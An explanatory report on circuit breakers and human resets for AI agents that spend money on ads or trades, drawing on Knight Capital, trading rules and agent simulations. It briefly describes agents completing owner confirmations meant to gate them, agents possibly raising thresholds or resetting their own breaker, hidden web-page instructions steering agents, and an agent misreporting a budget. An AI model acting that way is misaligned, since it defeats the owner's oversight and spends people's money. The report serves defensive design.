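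A constant threshold fails when normal spending is seasonal. Suppose the retailer plans to spend $3,000 on the day of its biggest sale. The $1,500 breaker would trip on data from the first 12 hours, in the middle of the sale. If the retailer raised the threshold to $3,500 all year, the mistaken budget would run for 18 hours on an ordinary day and cost $3,754 more than planned.

A better threshold is a multiple of each day's planned spending, such as 1.5 times. The plan could follow a calendar, similar to how Meta lets advertisers schedule temporary budget increases, such as from $100 to $120 on Saturday and Sunday. The agent must not be able to edit this calendar, because it could then raise its own threshold. Calculating the plan automatically from recent spending has a similar weakness, because a fault that slowly increases spending would also raise the average and therefore the threshold.

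Spending history can also become outdated even if the advertiser changes nothing. Google has changed how it spends the budgets of campaigns that run only on certain days. Google says a campaign scheduled for 16 or more days in a month can now spend the full 30.4 times its daily budget. A campaign with a $50 daily budget that runs on 20 days could therefore average $76 per active day. If it used to average $50, a threshold based on the old figures may be too low.

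### Thresholds in a denial-of-wallet study

*Persistent Billable State*, a paper on denial-of-wallet attacks (which run up a victim's bill), measured both overshoot and false trips. Its defence is four controls that software applies before each language model call, with three sets of limits.

| What the control limits | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens per session | 20,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
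| Input tokens per turn | 8,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Growth in input from one call to the next, in tokens | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| The same growth, as a multiple of the first input | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Turns in a row that use tools | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Cumulative cost | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

The growth control trips if growth passes either of its limits, but it ignores the multiple when growth is 2,000 tokens or less.

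The researchers replayed 41 recorded attacks against each of the three sets of limits, and the controls stopped all 123 replays. Recorded attacks can't adapt, so the researchers also tested the moderate limits with seven sequences they built, most of them designed to avoid the growth control. The most expensive sequence cost $0.105, 5% over the breaker's $0.10 threshold. Like Ye and Tan's monitor, the breaker can't cut short a call in progress. The retailer's breaker overshot its threshold by 67% because it had to wait hours for data.

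The moderate growth control raised false alarms in 2 of 1,050 harmless runs, or 0.19%. At that rate, an agent that ran 1,000 tasks a day would halt needlessly about twice a day. In both cases the first input was very small, so modest growth was a large multiple of it. A new ad campaign that spent $2 one day and $8 the next would pose the same problem. Setting a minimum for the first input in the calculation removed both false alarms, though the researchers chose this fix after seeing those results. A plain ceiling of 20,000 tokens also caused no false alarms, but it let through 26.1% of an attack on average, compared with 5.1% for the adjusted growth control.

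The limits disrupted long tasks more. The moderate limit of five tool-using turns in a row halted all 60 legitimate workflows of 8 to 12 steps. Applying that limit only when the input was growing too fast removed these halts, but the $0.10 cost breaker still stopped seven of the workflows. The most expensive of nine ordinary sessions in the study's cost measurements came to $0.025, a quarter of the breaker's limit, but spending on short tasks is a poor basis for a limit on long ones.

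The researchers then tried a budget that starts at $0.10 and rises to $0.13 and $0.16 as separate software, not the agent itself, confirms that the agent has reached set milestones. On 24 tasks with one model, agents completed 22 with this budget and 13 with a fixed $0.10. The average cost rose from $0.099 to $0.113. The experiment didn't test a fixed budget of $0.16, so some of the improvement may come from the larger allowance. The retailer could similarly raise a campaign's limit only after the shop's own order records show that the ads are producing sales.

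## What stops when the breaker trips

When the retailer's breaker trips, a campaign with a $5,000 daily budget is running alongside 19 correct ones, and the agent may be about to make more changes. The breaker can respond in four ways.

| Action | Effect on the account | How the owner reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse new commitments | The agent can't create campaigns or raise budgets, but existing campaigns keep spending | Lift the refusal |
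| Pause what is spending | Running campaigns stop showing ads | Activate them again |
| Cancel what is pending | Scheduled budget increases and unfilled share orders never take effect | Submit them again, perhaps at a worse price |
| Unwind what is done | The breaker deletes campaigns or sells shares | Often impossible |

A breaker that only refuses new commitments leaves the $5,000 daily budget in force. If it trips at 8 p.m. on a Friday and nobody looks at the account until 8 a.m. on Monday, the campaign can spend $12,500 in those 60 hours, compared with the $125 the plan allowed.

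Pausing the campaign stops this, but an agent that can still change the account may reactivate it, especially if it is instructed to keep 20 campaigns running. So the breaker should block new commitments before pausing the campaigns. Otherwise, the agent could launch another campaign between the two steps.

Pending items need separate treatment because they can take effect after the halt. An order to buy shares if the price drops to $95 stays at the exchange and may go through hours after the agent has stopped. A breaker can usually cancel such orders safely, except those that protect the customer, such as an order to sell shares if their price falls too far.

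The breaker should leave deletion and unwinding to a person. Pausing a campaign stops its spending just as deleting it would, but keeps the settings that the owner needs to find the mistake or to resume after a false trip. Selling shares is a new trade with its own cost, and the breaker would make it just when its data or the agent's behaviour is in doubt. The customer might also prefer to keep the shares.

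### How much to halt

Stopping all 20 campaigns for ten hours costs the retailer about $208 in profit, by the earlier estimate. Stopping one average campaign for the same time costs about $10. But stopping only one campaign works only if the breaker stops the right one. An agent that has confused dollars with cents once may also do it again in the next campaign.

The retailer can avoid most of this trade-off if the breaker withdraws the agent's write access to the whole account, then pauses only the campaigns whose budgets differ from the plan. The other 19 keep running on budgets that the agent can no longer change. The breaker pauses every campaign if the account is still spending too much when the delayed figures arrive, or if it can't identify which budgets are wrong.

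A breaker can usefully stop a group of campaigns instead of a single campaign or the whole account. CQG's *Emergency Controls* describes a trading platform screen where users can cancel unexecuted orders by customer, account, trader, contract or algorithm. An advertiser could similarly halt one strategy, such as all campaigns for winter coats, if each campaign carries a label with its strategy and the agent that created it.

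The widest halt covers every agent and suits a fault in software that the agents share. It has to include any helpers to which an agent has delegated work. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues argue in the Google DeepMind paper *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that overseers can't reliably interrupt a group of agents without tracking the tasks the agents have handed to one another. The paper proposes tiered circuit breakers for future markets in which large numbers of agents trade with each other. A mild response would raise transaction costs or limit the request rate for particular agents or parts of the market. The most severe would pause all non-essential activity. Possible triggers include volatility, a sudden rise in transactions between agents, and one group taking an abnormal share of resources.

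This proposal is untested, and it doesn't define which activity counts as essential. In trading, whether a halt saves money can depend on that definition. Suppose an agent buys $10,000 of a company's shares and is about to sell short $10,000 of a fund that tracks the whole market. Selling short means selling borrowed shares, which gains money if the price falls, so this trade hedges against a general market fall. If the breaker stops the agent between the two trades, a 5% market fall could cost the customer about $500.

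A partial halt can allow the hedge by refusing orders that increase the account's exposure and accepting those that reduce it. Software outside the agent has to determine which orders reduce exposure, and it should cap the permitted sales. Without a cap, the agent could sell $50,000 of the fund and replace one unwanted position with a larger one.

### When the breaker loses its data or connection

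A breaker without data can't distinguish normal spending from runaway spending. It can fail open, which lets spending continue, or fail closed, which stops it. If an agent can empty a wallet in seconds, the only safe choice is to fail closed immediately.

An advertiser can wait for late spending data because a gateway's own record of campaign budgets shows roughly how fast the account can spend. If the retailer's figures normally arrive three hours late, the breaker might block new commitments after four hours without an update. If the recorded budgets still total $1,000 a day, it could wait another eight hours before pausing the campaigns. That would normally mean about $333 of ads that the retailer wanted anyway. If the recorded budgets total $5,950 a day, the breaker should pause the faulty campaign at once, without waiting for spending data.

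Bad data can also arrive on time. If an account that usually spends $42 an hour reports zero spending for half a day, it has probably either stopped showing ads or stopped reporting them. Alerting a person when reported spending falls below a minimum would catch both problems.

Losing the connection to the platform is more dangerous, because the ads continue and the breaker can't send the command to pause them. One solution is to give each campaign an end date two days away and have the breaker extend it every day. If the breaker crashes, the extensions stop and so do the ads. The agent must not be able to extend the dates. Two days of ads at the faulty budget would still be expensive, so this works best alongside a spending limit set on the platform.

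Stock exchanges can also stop a firm's trading when its own systems fail. EU rules reproduced by Better Regulation require trading venues to be able to suspend a member's access and cancel its unexecuted orders at the member's request. An advertiser needs a similar backup, such as a login to the ad platform that works when the gateway is down.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a software fault at the American brokerage Knight Capital ran for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), places the fault in Knight's order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the SEC's findings.

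Knight had written new code for the router, but a technician failed to copy it to one of eight servers. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a marker on the new orders switched it on. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg.

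Without the counter, Power Peg never stopped. It generated more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 small customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and short positions of about $3.15 billion. A halt on buying alone would not have prevented the short positions, which made up nearly half of the total.

From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled." Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

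The unwanted positions collected in an account with a limit of $2 million. If they built up evenly, they passed that limit in about one second. But Knight had never connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. Its main risk monitor gave no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff noticed the positions growing when the market opened, but they couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from because the account held positions from several sources.

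Staff then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. If Knight had disconnected the router first, the wrong diagnosis would have wasted time but not created more trades. Elsewhere in the firm, some strategies shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits, but the router had no such control.

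### What the trading rules require

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5. The rule binds brokers and dealers that have access to an exchange or similar trading system, including those that give customers access. The text in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires controls reasonably designed to reject:

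- orders that would exceed credit or capital thresholds, set in advance for each customer and for the broker as a whole;
- orders outside appropriate limits on price or size, checked individually or over a short period;
- orders that appear to be duplicates.

The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these financial limits, review them at least once a year and have its chief executive certify them. *Market Access Rule*, from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, lists firms with unreasonable thresholds and firms that let an exchange set their thresholds without their input.

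The rule requires what this report calls hard caps, but it doesn't say that crossing a threshold must stop all trading until a person resets the breaker. It also doesn't bind a customer who connects an agent to a brokerage account, and its financial limits exist to contain the broker's exposure. If an agent loses a customer's $10,000 on bad trades paid for in cash, the broker may have lost nothing, so the customer needs a separate limit.

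The EU's RTS 6 standards bind investment firms that trade by algorithm. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, summarise the two relevant requirements as checks on orders before they go out and a kill function. Article 12 of RTS 6 defines the kill function as the ability to immediately cancel any or all unexecuted orders at any or all trading venues. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. Knight's staff lacked this kind of information when they looked at the account full of unexplained positions.

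Article 12 requires the ability to cancel unexecuted orders, but it sets no loss at which cancellation must happen automatically. Cancelling those orders also doesn't stop a faulty program from sending new ones. A firm with a router like Knight's would have to block new orders too, or the router would immediately replace the cancelled ones.

These standards can apply to a language model. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026) reports that EU law defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders. ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, says this can include trading in which people intervene, according to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*. An investment firm whose agent chooses how many shares to buy would therefore probably be covered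 even if an employee approved each order. A private customer using the same agent would not be an investment firm. Neither RTS 6 nor the American rule covers advertising budgets or cloud bills.

### Trading agents built on language models

Published designs for language-model traders mostly lack the controls that these rules require of conventional algorithms. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs and found none that described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model. TradingAgents, a widely used system, took more than 240 seconds to make a decision even in its fastest configuration, which is long enough for over 350,000 trades at Knight's average pace.

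Seven of the designs had released code, and none of it enforced a position limit or a stop-loss outside the model. (A stop-loss sells a holding once its price falls to a set level.) The QuantAgent paper describes a risk-monitoring agent and a stop-loss, but the system's released code contains neither. None of the seven releases can place an order, so the danger comes when someone connects one to a brokerage account and assumes that the limits are there.

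Wang and Saxena built a simulated market to estimate what the missing controls could cost. They first asked three models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google, what to do with 300 shares under various conditions. Given an unsourced headline about an accounting investigation, the OpenAI model sold in 77% of cases and the other two always sold. Each sale was of all or nearly all the shares.

The simulation then gave each agent 300 shares of one stock, worth $100 a share, and had it buy or sell with the probabilities measured in those answers. Each agent decided every 240 seconds. Other simulated traders bought when the price fell below $100, but heavy selling could overwhelm them. The researchers tested three shocks: the fake headline, a large sale by an outside trader, and an even larger one modelled on the 2010 Flash Crash, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within an hour.

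They also tested two controls that worked without the model. A fast interrupt froze new orders for ten minutes if the price fell within 60 seconds by more than three standard deviations of its normal one-minute movement. Hard limits capped each agent at 300 shares and stopped it from trading once it had lost 3% of the value of a full position. The table gives the deepest price fall in each run, averaged over 50 runs with 400 agents based on the DeepSeek model.

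| Controls | Fake headline | Large sale | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Fast interrupt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Both | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Without controls, the headline caused a fall of at least 5% in every run. With both controls, the agents no longer caused crashes. The 2010-sized crash, which began outside the agents, still happened, but it was no worse than in a market without them. Agents based on the OpenAI model didn't worsen the two sales even without controls, because that model didn't trade on price changes alone.

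The experiment also gives a strong reason not to unwind automatically. With a stop-loss at the same level instead of the 3% halt, 400 of 450 shocks ended with the price falling by more than half. The first agents to sell pushed the price down, which triggered sales by others. The halt avoided this by stopping the agents without selling their shares.

The interrupt sometimes froze trading when nothing was wrong. In a calm hour, this happened an average of 0.6 times with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with 400 Google agents, or about 4 and 16 false halts over a trading day of six and a half hours. Each freeze ended by itself after ten minutes, so these false halts did little harm. A latched breaker with the same threshold would have needed a person to reset it each time, but the experiment didn't test one.

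The size of the crashes depends on some artificial conditions. The simulated stock was thinly traded, and all agents took the same time to decide, so their sales arrived close together. When the decision time varied between 60 and 600 seconds, the headline crashed the market in only 13% of runs with 400 agents, but still in 97% with 600. The agents also followed a table of probabilities instead of consulting a model each time. In a smaller check of 15 runs, the OpenAI model made the decisions live after the headline, and the market crashed as often as with the table.

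The price in the main experiment tended to return to $100, which favours any control that stops people from selling at the bottom. Wang and Saxena therefore also tested true bad news that permanently cut the stock's value by 8%. Agents without controls still sold too cheaply, and their investors ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind those who held their shares. With both controls, the price settled within 0.1% of the stock's new value. But each agent held a single stock and had no hedge to complete, so the simulation can't measure how much a halt would cost a trader who had completed only half of a trade.

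## The human reset after a halt

When a breaker pauses the retailer's $5,000 campaign, the wrong budget is still in the account, and whatever made the agent convert dollars to cents twice is still unfixed. If the breaker let spending resume at midnight, when the day's total returns to zero, the account would spend $2,512 each day before the ads stopped, or about $75,000 in 30 days against a plan of $30,000. A latched breaker prevents this by keeping spending paused until a person resets it.

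Some causes of a halt pass without help, such as a rush of customers, which can end within an hour. But the breaker measures only amounts of money, so it can't distinguish a rush from a fault, and mistaking a fault for a rush usually costs more than the opposite mistake.

### Precedents in machinery, reactors and exchanges

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for emergency stops known as ISO 13850, separates the reset from the restart. After someone presses the stop button, the machine must stay stopped, and start commands must have no effect, until a person deliberately resets it. The reset must not start the machine, only allow a later start command to work. According to ANSI, the American standards body, the stop lasts until the reset so that the hazard doesn't accidentally return. Significant changes in the previous edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006),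 included manual reset and stop buttons that latch mechanically.

A spend breaker can copy this arrangement. During the halt, it blocks the agent's commands to activate campaigns. The reset removes the block but leaves every campaign paused, and a person then activates the ones they have checked. If the reset also reactivated the campaigns, someone who clicked it just to clear a warning would restart spending from the $5,000 budget.

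A spend breaker trips by itself, unlike an emergency stop, which a person has to press. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive for sites with major industrial hazards, says automatic trips should not reset themselves without adequate justification, so a designer who wants an automatic reset has to make the case for it. The guidance also describes interlocks, which block individual dangerous actions, as self-resetting by nature. A hard cap resembles an interlock because it needs no reset after refusing a payment.

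In nuclear plants, a protective action must run to completion once it has begun. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std. 603* (2007) directs reviewers of reactor safety systems to look for "seal-in" features that ensure this. A spend breaker needs something similar because pausing 20 campaigns can take 20 commands. If measured spending falls below the threshold after the twelfth command, the breaker should still pause the other eight campaigns.

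The closest precedent is a kill switch on Nasdaq's stock markets, because it trips at a dollar limit. According to Nasdaq, a trading firm sets a limit on the total value of its trades in a day, which can include its open orders. The exchange emails the firm as the total passes 50, 75, 85, 90 and 95% of the limit. If the total exceeds the limit, the exchange stops accepting the firm's orders and cancels its open ones. The firm then has to phone Nasdaq's trade desk to get the limit reset. The rule, published in the Federal Register (2014), likewise requires the firm to request reactivation before it can trade again.

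On Nasdaq's options market, firms trigger the kill switch themselves. A firm then can't enter new orders until it makes a verbal request and exchange staff re-enable its access (Federal Register, *Order Approving Proposed Rule Change To Adopt a Kill Switch for NOM*, 2015). The exchange also informs the firm's clearing firm if it has asked for notice, because the clearing firm accepts financial responsibility for the trades. A sister exchange had the same procedure (Federal Register, 2019). The details have since changed. The Federal Register (2021) describes market makers sending the exchange a re-entry request, and reports a plan to drop the tool for removing their quotes because few wanted it. The kill switch rule was still in force in May 2026, when the exchange filed to align it with a sister exchange's rule (Federal Register, *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed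 Rule Change*, 2026).

A phone call or a request shows that the firm wants to resume, but not that it has fixed its software. An advertiser should require evidence of a fix before a reset, because nobody else will check.

### Software breakers that retry by themselves

Programmers already use the term "circuit breaker" for a control that resets itself. It protects a program that depends on another service. If several requests to the service fail, the breaker rejects further requests immediately, so the program doesn't wait for answers that won't come. After a pause of perhaps 30 seconds, the breaker lets a test request through. If the test succeeds, normal traffic resumes. If it fails, the breaker pauses again.

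Automatic retry works well for a failed connection. The service may recover without any change to the program, a test request costs almost nothing, and a successful one is good evidence that the service is back. When an agent misspends money, the fault is usually on the owner's side and doesn't resolve by itself. A test purchase spends real money, and it would succeed even with the fault still present, because an ad platform accepts a $5,000 budget as readily as a $50 one. A developer who uses a circuit breaker library to control spending should therefore turn off its automatic retry.

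Some connection faults also require a person to acknowledge them. The OPC Foundation's *Motivation for SAPI Operator Acknowledge (OperatorAckConsumer)* covers safety messages between industrial machines. If faulty messages become too frequent, the receiving machine switches to safe substitute values and cannot use real values again until an operator acknowledges the fault. A timeout requires acknowledgment only if the particular safety function calls for it.

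A spend breaker could make a similar distinction. If it halted the account only because spending figures stopped arriving, it could resume automatically once the missing figures came in and showed normal spending. If the figures showed overspending, or some hours were still missing, the halt should stay in place until a person resets it.

### Resetting the retailer's breaker

Suppose the $5,000 budget took effect at midnight and the breaker paused all 20 campaigns shortly after 10 a.m. The person who resets it should take these steps in order:

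1. Confirm that spending has stopped. Every campaign should show as paused, and the total should level off. The platform reports about $1,748 when the breaker trips, and another $764 over the next three hours for ads that had already run. A rising total during that time doesn't mean the halt has failed.
2. Find the cause. The person compares each budget with the plan, finds the $5,000, and uses the gateway's log to trace the instruction that set it. The agent can help with the search, but the person should check its explanation against the log.
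3. Correct or remove the faulty items. This means restoring the $50 budget, fixing the conversion and cancelling any repeat attempts still waiting to run. On Google, the campaign should stay paused until the next day, because its limit for today still reflects the $5,000 budget.
4. Decide on the counter. The day's total of $2,512 is already above the $1,500 threshold, so the breaker would trip again immediately if the person left both unchanged.
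5. Restart at a lower limit. The person activates the 19 correct campaigns first and returns the agent's write access last.
6. Watch the account until the figures cover the period after the restart. With a three-hour reporting delay, a restart at 3 p.m. produces no new spending figures until 6 p.m., so half an hour of watching would reveal nothing.
7. Record who reset the breaker, when, what had gone wrong, what they changed and which limit now applies. These records also show how many trips were false, which the owner needs to know when adjusting the threshold.

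People are most tempted to skip the second step, finding the cause, because a reset clears the warning whether or not they understand it. *Intended resetting*, from the industrial switch maker IDEC, quotes ISO 13850 as saying that a machine's instructions must call for an inspection to find the reason for the stop before anyone releases the button. The NRC reached a similar position after failures of automatic shutdown at the Salem nuclear plant, and its list of actions for plant operators begins with a review after each trip. A hasty diagnosis can also do damage, as when Knight's staff removed working code and spread the fault.

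The fourth step can cost the most. If the person sets the counter to zero while the fault remains, the account can spend another $2,512 before the next halt. Three such resets would bring the total to $10,048. It is safer to leave the day's total as it is and give the account a separate allowance for the remaining hours. At 3 p.m. the retailer plans to spend $375 more that day, so an allowance of 1.5 times that would be $562.50. If the fault were still there, the account would spend $1,575 before the next halt. Most of that is overshoot, which a lower limit doesn't reduce.

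The monthly total should still include the $2,512, because that money has been spent. Even a refund shouldn't give the agent more to spend until someone has looked into it. Similarly, under Nasdaq's kill switch, a cancelled trade still counts towards the firm's limit.

The breaker can enforce parts of this procedure. *Manual reset function*, a clause from a machinery standard quoted on a forum for control engineers, allows a reset only if all safety functions and safeguards are working. A spend breaker could likewise block a reset while its spending data is missing or it is disconnected from the platform. It could also require the person to enter a cause, although they could get past this by typing "fixed" instead of a real explanation.

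If several accounts have tripped, the person should reset them one at a time. When asked whether a control centre could reset the emergency stops on several machines at once, the safety equipment maker Pilz answered that ISO 13850 allows a reset only at the device someone used to trigger the stop. A single "resume all" button for the retailer's five accounts would make it easy to check one account and restart the other four without checking them.

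### Resets that nobody decides on

A breaker designed to latch can still reset itself in practice. A prepaid balance works much like a latched breaker, since an empty account stays empty until someone adds money, but automatic top-up adds the money without that person. Branden Jenkins, the chief executive of the software company Maxio who complained about the missing refund button, had set his account to buy credit in steps of $1,000. The top-up charged his card without further approval, and he discovered the cost when he checked his phone at dinner, according to Mint, which retells his interview with Fortune. Maxio's staff had spending limits and needed permission to exceed them, but Jenkins had no limit. If his agent had kept up that pace during a two-week absence, it would have cost him about $7,000.

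Monthly budgets have the same weakness. On the gateway described by Fastly, a key that reaches its $400 limit stops working until the next month, unless an administrator raises or removes the limit. If a faulty agent is still running on the first of the month and spends $25 a minute, as in the earlier example, it would use up the new $400 in 16 minutes. Over a year, the same fault could cost $4,800 without anyone choosing to let it continue.

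Automatic renewal is reasonable for an engineer who reaches the limit on the 29th after a month of normal work, but reaching it on the 3rd suggests a fault. A gateway could renew the budget automatically if spending was close to the expected pace, and require a human reset if the money ran out early.

The table lists several ways in which a halt can end without a decision.

| What lets spending resume | How the owner can prevent it |
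|---|---|
| A daily or monthly total returns to zero | Store the halt separately from the total |
| A card tops up a prepaid balance | Turn off top-ups, or limit how many can happen in a month |
| The breaker restarts and loses its record of the trip | Save the trip permanently and check for it at startup |
| A scheduled task reactivates paused campaigns | Make the gateway refuse all activations during a halt |
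| An administrator raises the limit after every block | Require a recorded cause before each increase |

Schneider Electric's *Implementation of safety requirements from applicable standards* describes an emergency-stop function that can block a restart after the safety controller starts up. Settings determine whether it does this and whether it resets automatically after an emergency stop. The owner of a spend breaker should check similar settings after every software update and ensure that the agent cannot change them.

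Administrators who raise limits out of habit are harder to deal with, because a person does make each decision. If someone raises the limit within a minute every time the breaker trips, the threshold is probably too low or the person has stopped looking. Either problem would show up in the records of past resets.

### Who may reset

The person who resets the breaker should be able to find the fault and have the authority to risk the money again. In a small shop, that is probably the owner. In a larger company, the employee who runs the campaigns may understand the fault best, but they may also be under pressure to restart the ads. The company could let that employee reset the breaker after a small loss and require a second person after a large one.

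Nuclear regulation has a strict version of this. When a reactor has been shut down for serious performance problems, an NRC official approves a restart checklist, takes responsibility for approving the restart and issues an authorisation letter, according to the NRC. Some cases also need higher-level approval. A retailer has little need for a letter, but it should name the people who may reset the breaker and notify whoever pays the bill, as the options exchange notifies the clearing firm.

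People also make mistakes under pressure. HSE says designers typically assume that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action one time in ten, or at best one time in a hundred. These figures come from industrial plants and are only a rough guide for advertising. Still, if one reset in ten left the fault in place, the expected cost of each reset would be about $251 with a full $1,500 allowance and $157 with the lower one.

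The agent must have no way to reset the breaker, either directly or by other means such as raising the threshold, editing the record of the trip, changing the spending calendar or restarting the breaker with different settings. An agent trying to keep 20 campaigns running has a reason to end the halt, and it may itself be what failed. Another agent should not perform the reset either, since it may share the same fault or rely on a mistaken report from the first one. An agent can prepare the list of budgets for a person to check.

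The channel the owner uses to confirm a reset needs the same separation. In tests reported in *I-HITL*, agents with access to the owner's messages could complete a confirmation meant for the owner. The confirmation should go through a device and an account that the agent can neither read nor control. Separation also helps when nothing is trying to evade the breaker. According to the Federal Register, one of Nasdaq's options exchanges added a separate kill switch interface so that firms could use it even if their own systems had failed.

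### The cost of waiting until morning

A latched breaker that trips at 11 p.m. may keep an account halted until someone starts work at 9 a.m. If the trip was false, the retailer loses about $208 in profit over those ten hours. An automatic reset would save that sum but, if the fault were real, would allow about $2,090 of further overspending. Ignoring any sales from the extra ads, waiting is cheaper if more than about 9% of trips are real:

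$208 ÷ ($208 + $2,090) = 9%

For a business that would lose $5,000 in a night, the same calculation gives 71%, so the objection to waiting is much stronger there.

Such a business can pay someone to be on call. If that person resets a false trip within half an hour, the retailer's loss falls from $208 to about $10. But with four false trips a year, the retailer would save at most about $800, so it should probably accept the wait. A person woken at 3 a.m. is also likely to reset the breaker without checking why it tripped. The company can reduce this risk by letting the person on call restart only campaigns whose budgets match the plan, and leaving the day shift to restore the agent's write access.

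A partial halt reduces the cost of waiting for a human reset without waking anyone. If only the $5,000 campaign is paused, the retailer loses that campaign's sales and the changes the agent would have made overnight, but nothing else.

The retailer can also let the agent resume before anyone fully understands the cause, if a person approves each action. The agent can then do useful work while the investigation continues, but only when someone is awake to approve it. Someone would also have to approve a second $5,000 budget.

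Manual resets can also fail. An episode of Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast*, on safety in the process industries, recounts an ice storm in Ohio that froze every manual reset in place, and discusses when an automatic reset is safer. A spend breaker's owner may likewise be unable to reset it because they have lost their phone or are on a long flight. The owner should therefore name a second person and give them their own way to reset the breaker, which the agent must also be unable to access.

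The case for an automatic reset is strongest when the halt itself does harm. The NRC faced this problem with devices that switch off a reactor's emergency equipment to protect the equipment from damage. According to the NRC, keeping more of these devices active causes more false shutoffs, which may complicate recovery from an accident. An agent that pays for the servers behind the retailer's online shop presents a smaller version of the problem, because halting its payments could close the shop. Even here, the owner can avoid an automatic reset by exempting a short list of essential payments from the halt, each with its own hard cap and a payee that the agent can't change.

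## Creating campaigns and payments in a paused state

A human reset comes after the account has lost money. Creating campaigns and payments paused by default can let a person catch a wrong budget before any money is spent. Meta and X both build this default into the tools they offer to agents, but neither company's default guarantees that a person decides whether spending starts.

### From a draft to a running campaign

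An agent builds a Meta advertisement in parts. Meta's *Tutorials and Recipes* (2026) gives the sequence for the command-line tool:

1. Create the campaign, with an objective such as website traffic and a daily budget.
2. Create an ad set inside it, which determines who sees the ads.
3. Create the creative, meaning the image, text and link.
4. Create the ad, which joins the creative to the ad set.
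5. Activate the campaign, the ad set and the ad, with a separate command for each.

Ads run only when all three levels are active. Meta's ads server, which assistants such as ChatGPT connect through, also creates these items paused, according to Meta's *Ad creation and management* (2026).

The social network X is stricter than Meta's command-line tool, which accepts "active" as a starting status. X says its ads server always creates campaigns and line items paused, and that they spend nothing until explicitly activated. A line item is roughly X's equivalent of an ad set and holds the budget and schedule.

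### What a person can check in the draft

An agent's summary of what it did can differ from the draft it created. For example, an agent that has converted dollars to cents twice may well report a new campaign "at $50 a day", the figure it started from, when the draft contains a daily budget of $5,000, which is the amount the platform will use.

A person can also check the end date, the countries, the link and the appearance of the ad. Meta's server can render a preview of the ad as it would look in a feed, a story or a short video. The preview makes it easy to spot a cropped headline or the wrong product photograph, which a text summary would probably leave out. It doesn't show the budget, so the person has to check that separately.

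Reviewers can easily miss some figures. On X, a reviewer who opens only the campaign won't see the line item's budget. On Meta, the budget may sit on the campaign or on each ad set, so ten ad sets at $50 a day add up to $500 a day. Meta notes that its command-line tool lists only ten campaigns unless the user asks for more, so by default a reviewer would see half of the retailer's 20. The tool's standard columns also leave out the campaign's lifetime spending limit.

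The draft can change after a person has checked it. Meta's activation command contains the campaign's ID and new status, but not its budget. If a person checks a $50 draft at 9:00, the agent changes it to $5,000 at 9:05, and the person activates it at 9:10, the campaign starts with a $5,000 budget. To prevent this, the owner can bar the agent from editing a draft once it is ready for review, or have a gateway save the reviewed settings and block activation if they have changed.

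### Who can activate

The pause is a human control only if the agent can't end it. Meta's command-line tool activates a campaign with the same "update" command that renames it or changes its budget. Meta documents a confirmation prompt for deleting a campaign but none for activating one, so turning off the tool's prompts, as Holstein and colleagues allow for unattended use, makes little difference to activation.

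Meta's ads server has a separate activation tool, and Meta says the "AI client asks for confirmation before activation." The client is the program that connects the model to the server. It could be ChatGPT or a script the advertiser wrote, and a script doesn't have to include a confirmation step.

Login permissions don't solve the problem either. X has separate permissions for reading, writing and media, and the write permission covers both creating and activating campaigns. If an owner withholds it, the agent can't create drafts either. Meta's *Get started* (2026) lists seven permissions for a login token, and none is specific to activation.

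Meta (2026) warns that an agent can do anything its permissions allow, even when the instruction comes from hidden text in a web page or document. It advises against giving write permission to agents that process untrusted material. Followed strictly, this advice would rule out an agent that reads competitors' websites before writing ads. For new campaigns, a reasonable compromise is to let the agent create them but not activate them, because hidden text could then produce a bad draft but not a running ad.

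Meta's rules for agents are the most promising way to withhold it. Levitan and Patel reported in September 2026 that developers can set these rules through software for many accounts at once and apply them as soon as a client connects. An account can start as read-only or "approval-required" and gain permissions later. The rules can also block agents from creating campaigns or setting budgets above a limit, according to Pipeboard's *Meta Ads MCP not working?* (2026). Pipeboard sells a competing connector, but it has little reason to exaggerate Meta's controls.

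Neither Levitan and Patel nor Pipeboard mentions a rule that blocks activation but allows editing. The approval-required posture might do this, and a separate activation tool should make such a rule simple to write, but an owner should check before relying on this. Meta Business Suite, where administrators manage their accounts, lists the actions agents may take on each ad account.

The rules are also part of Meta's ads server, and an agent may be able to manage ads without going through it. Meta's *Ads CLI* (2026) explains that the command-line tool works through the Marketing API, Meta's general interface for advertising software. Gumloop's connector uses the same API and can activate campaigns. The server's rules probably don't apply to either tool.

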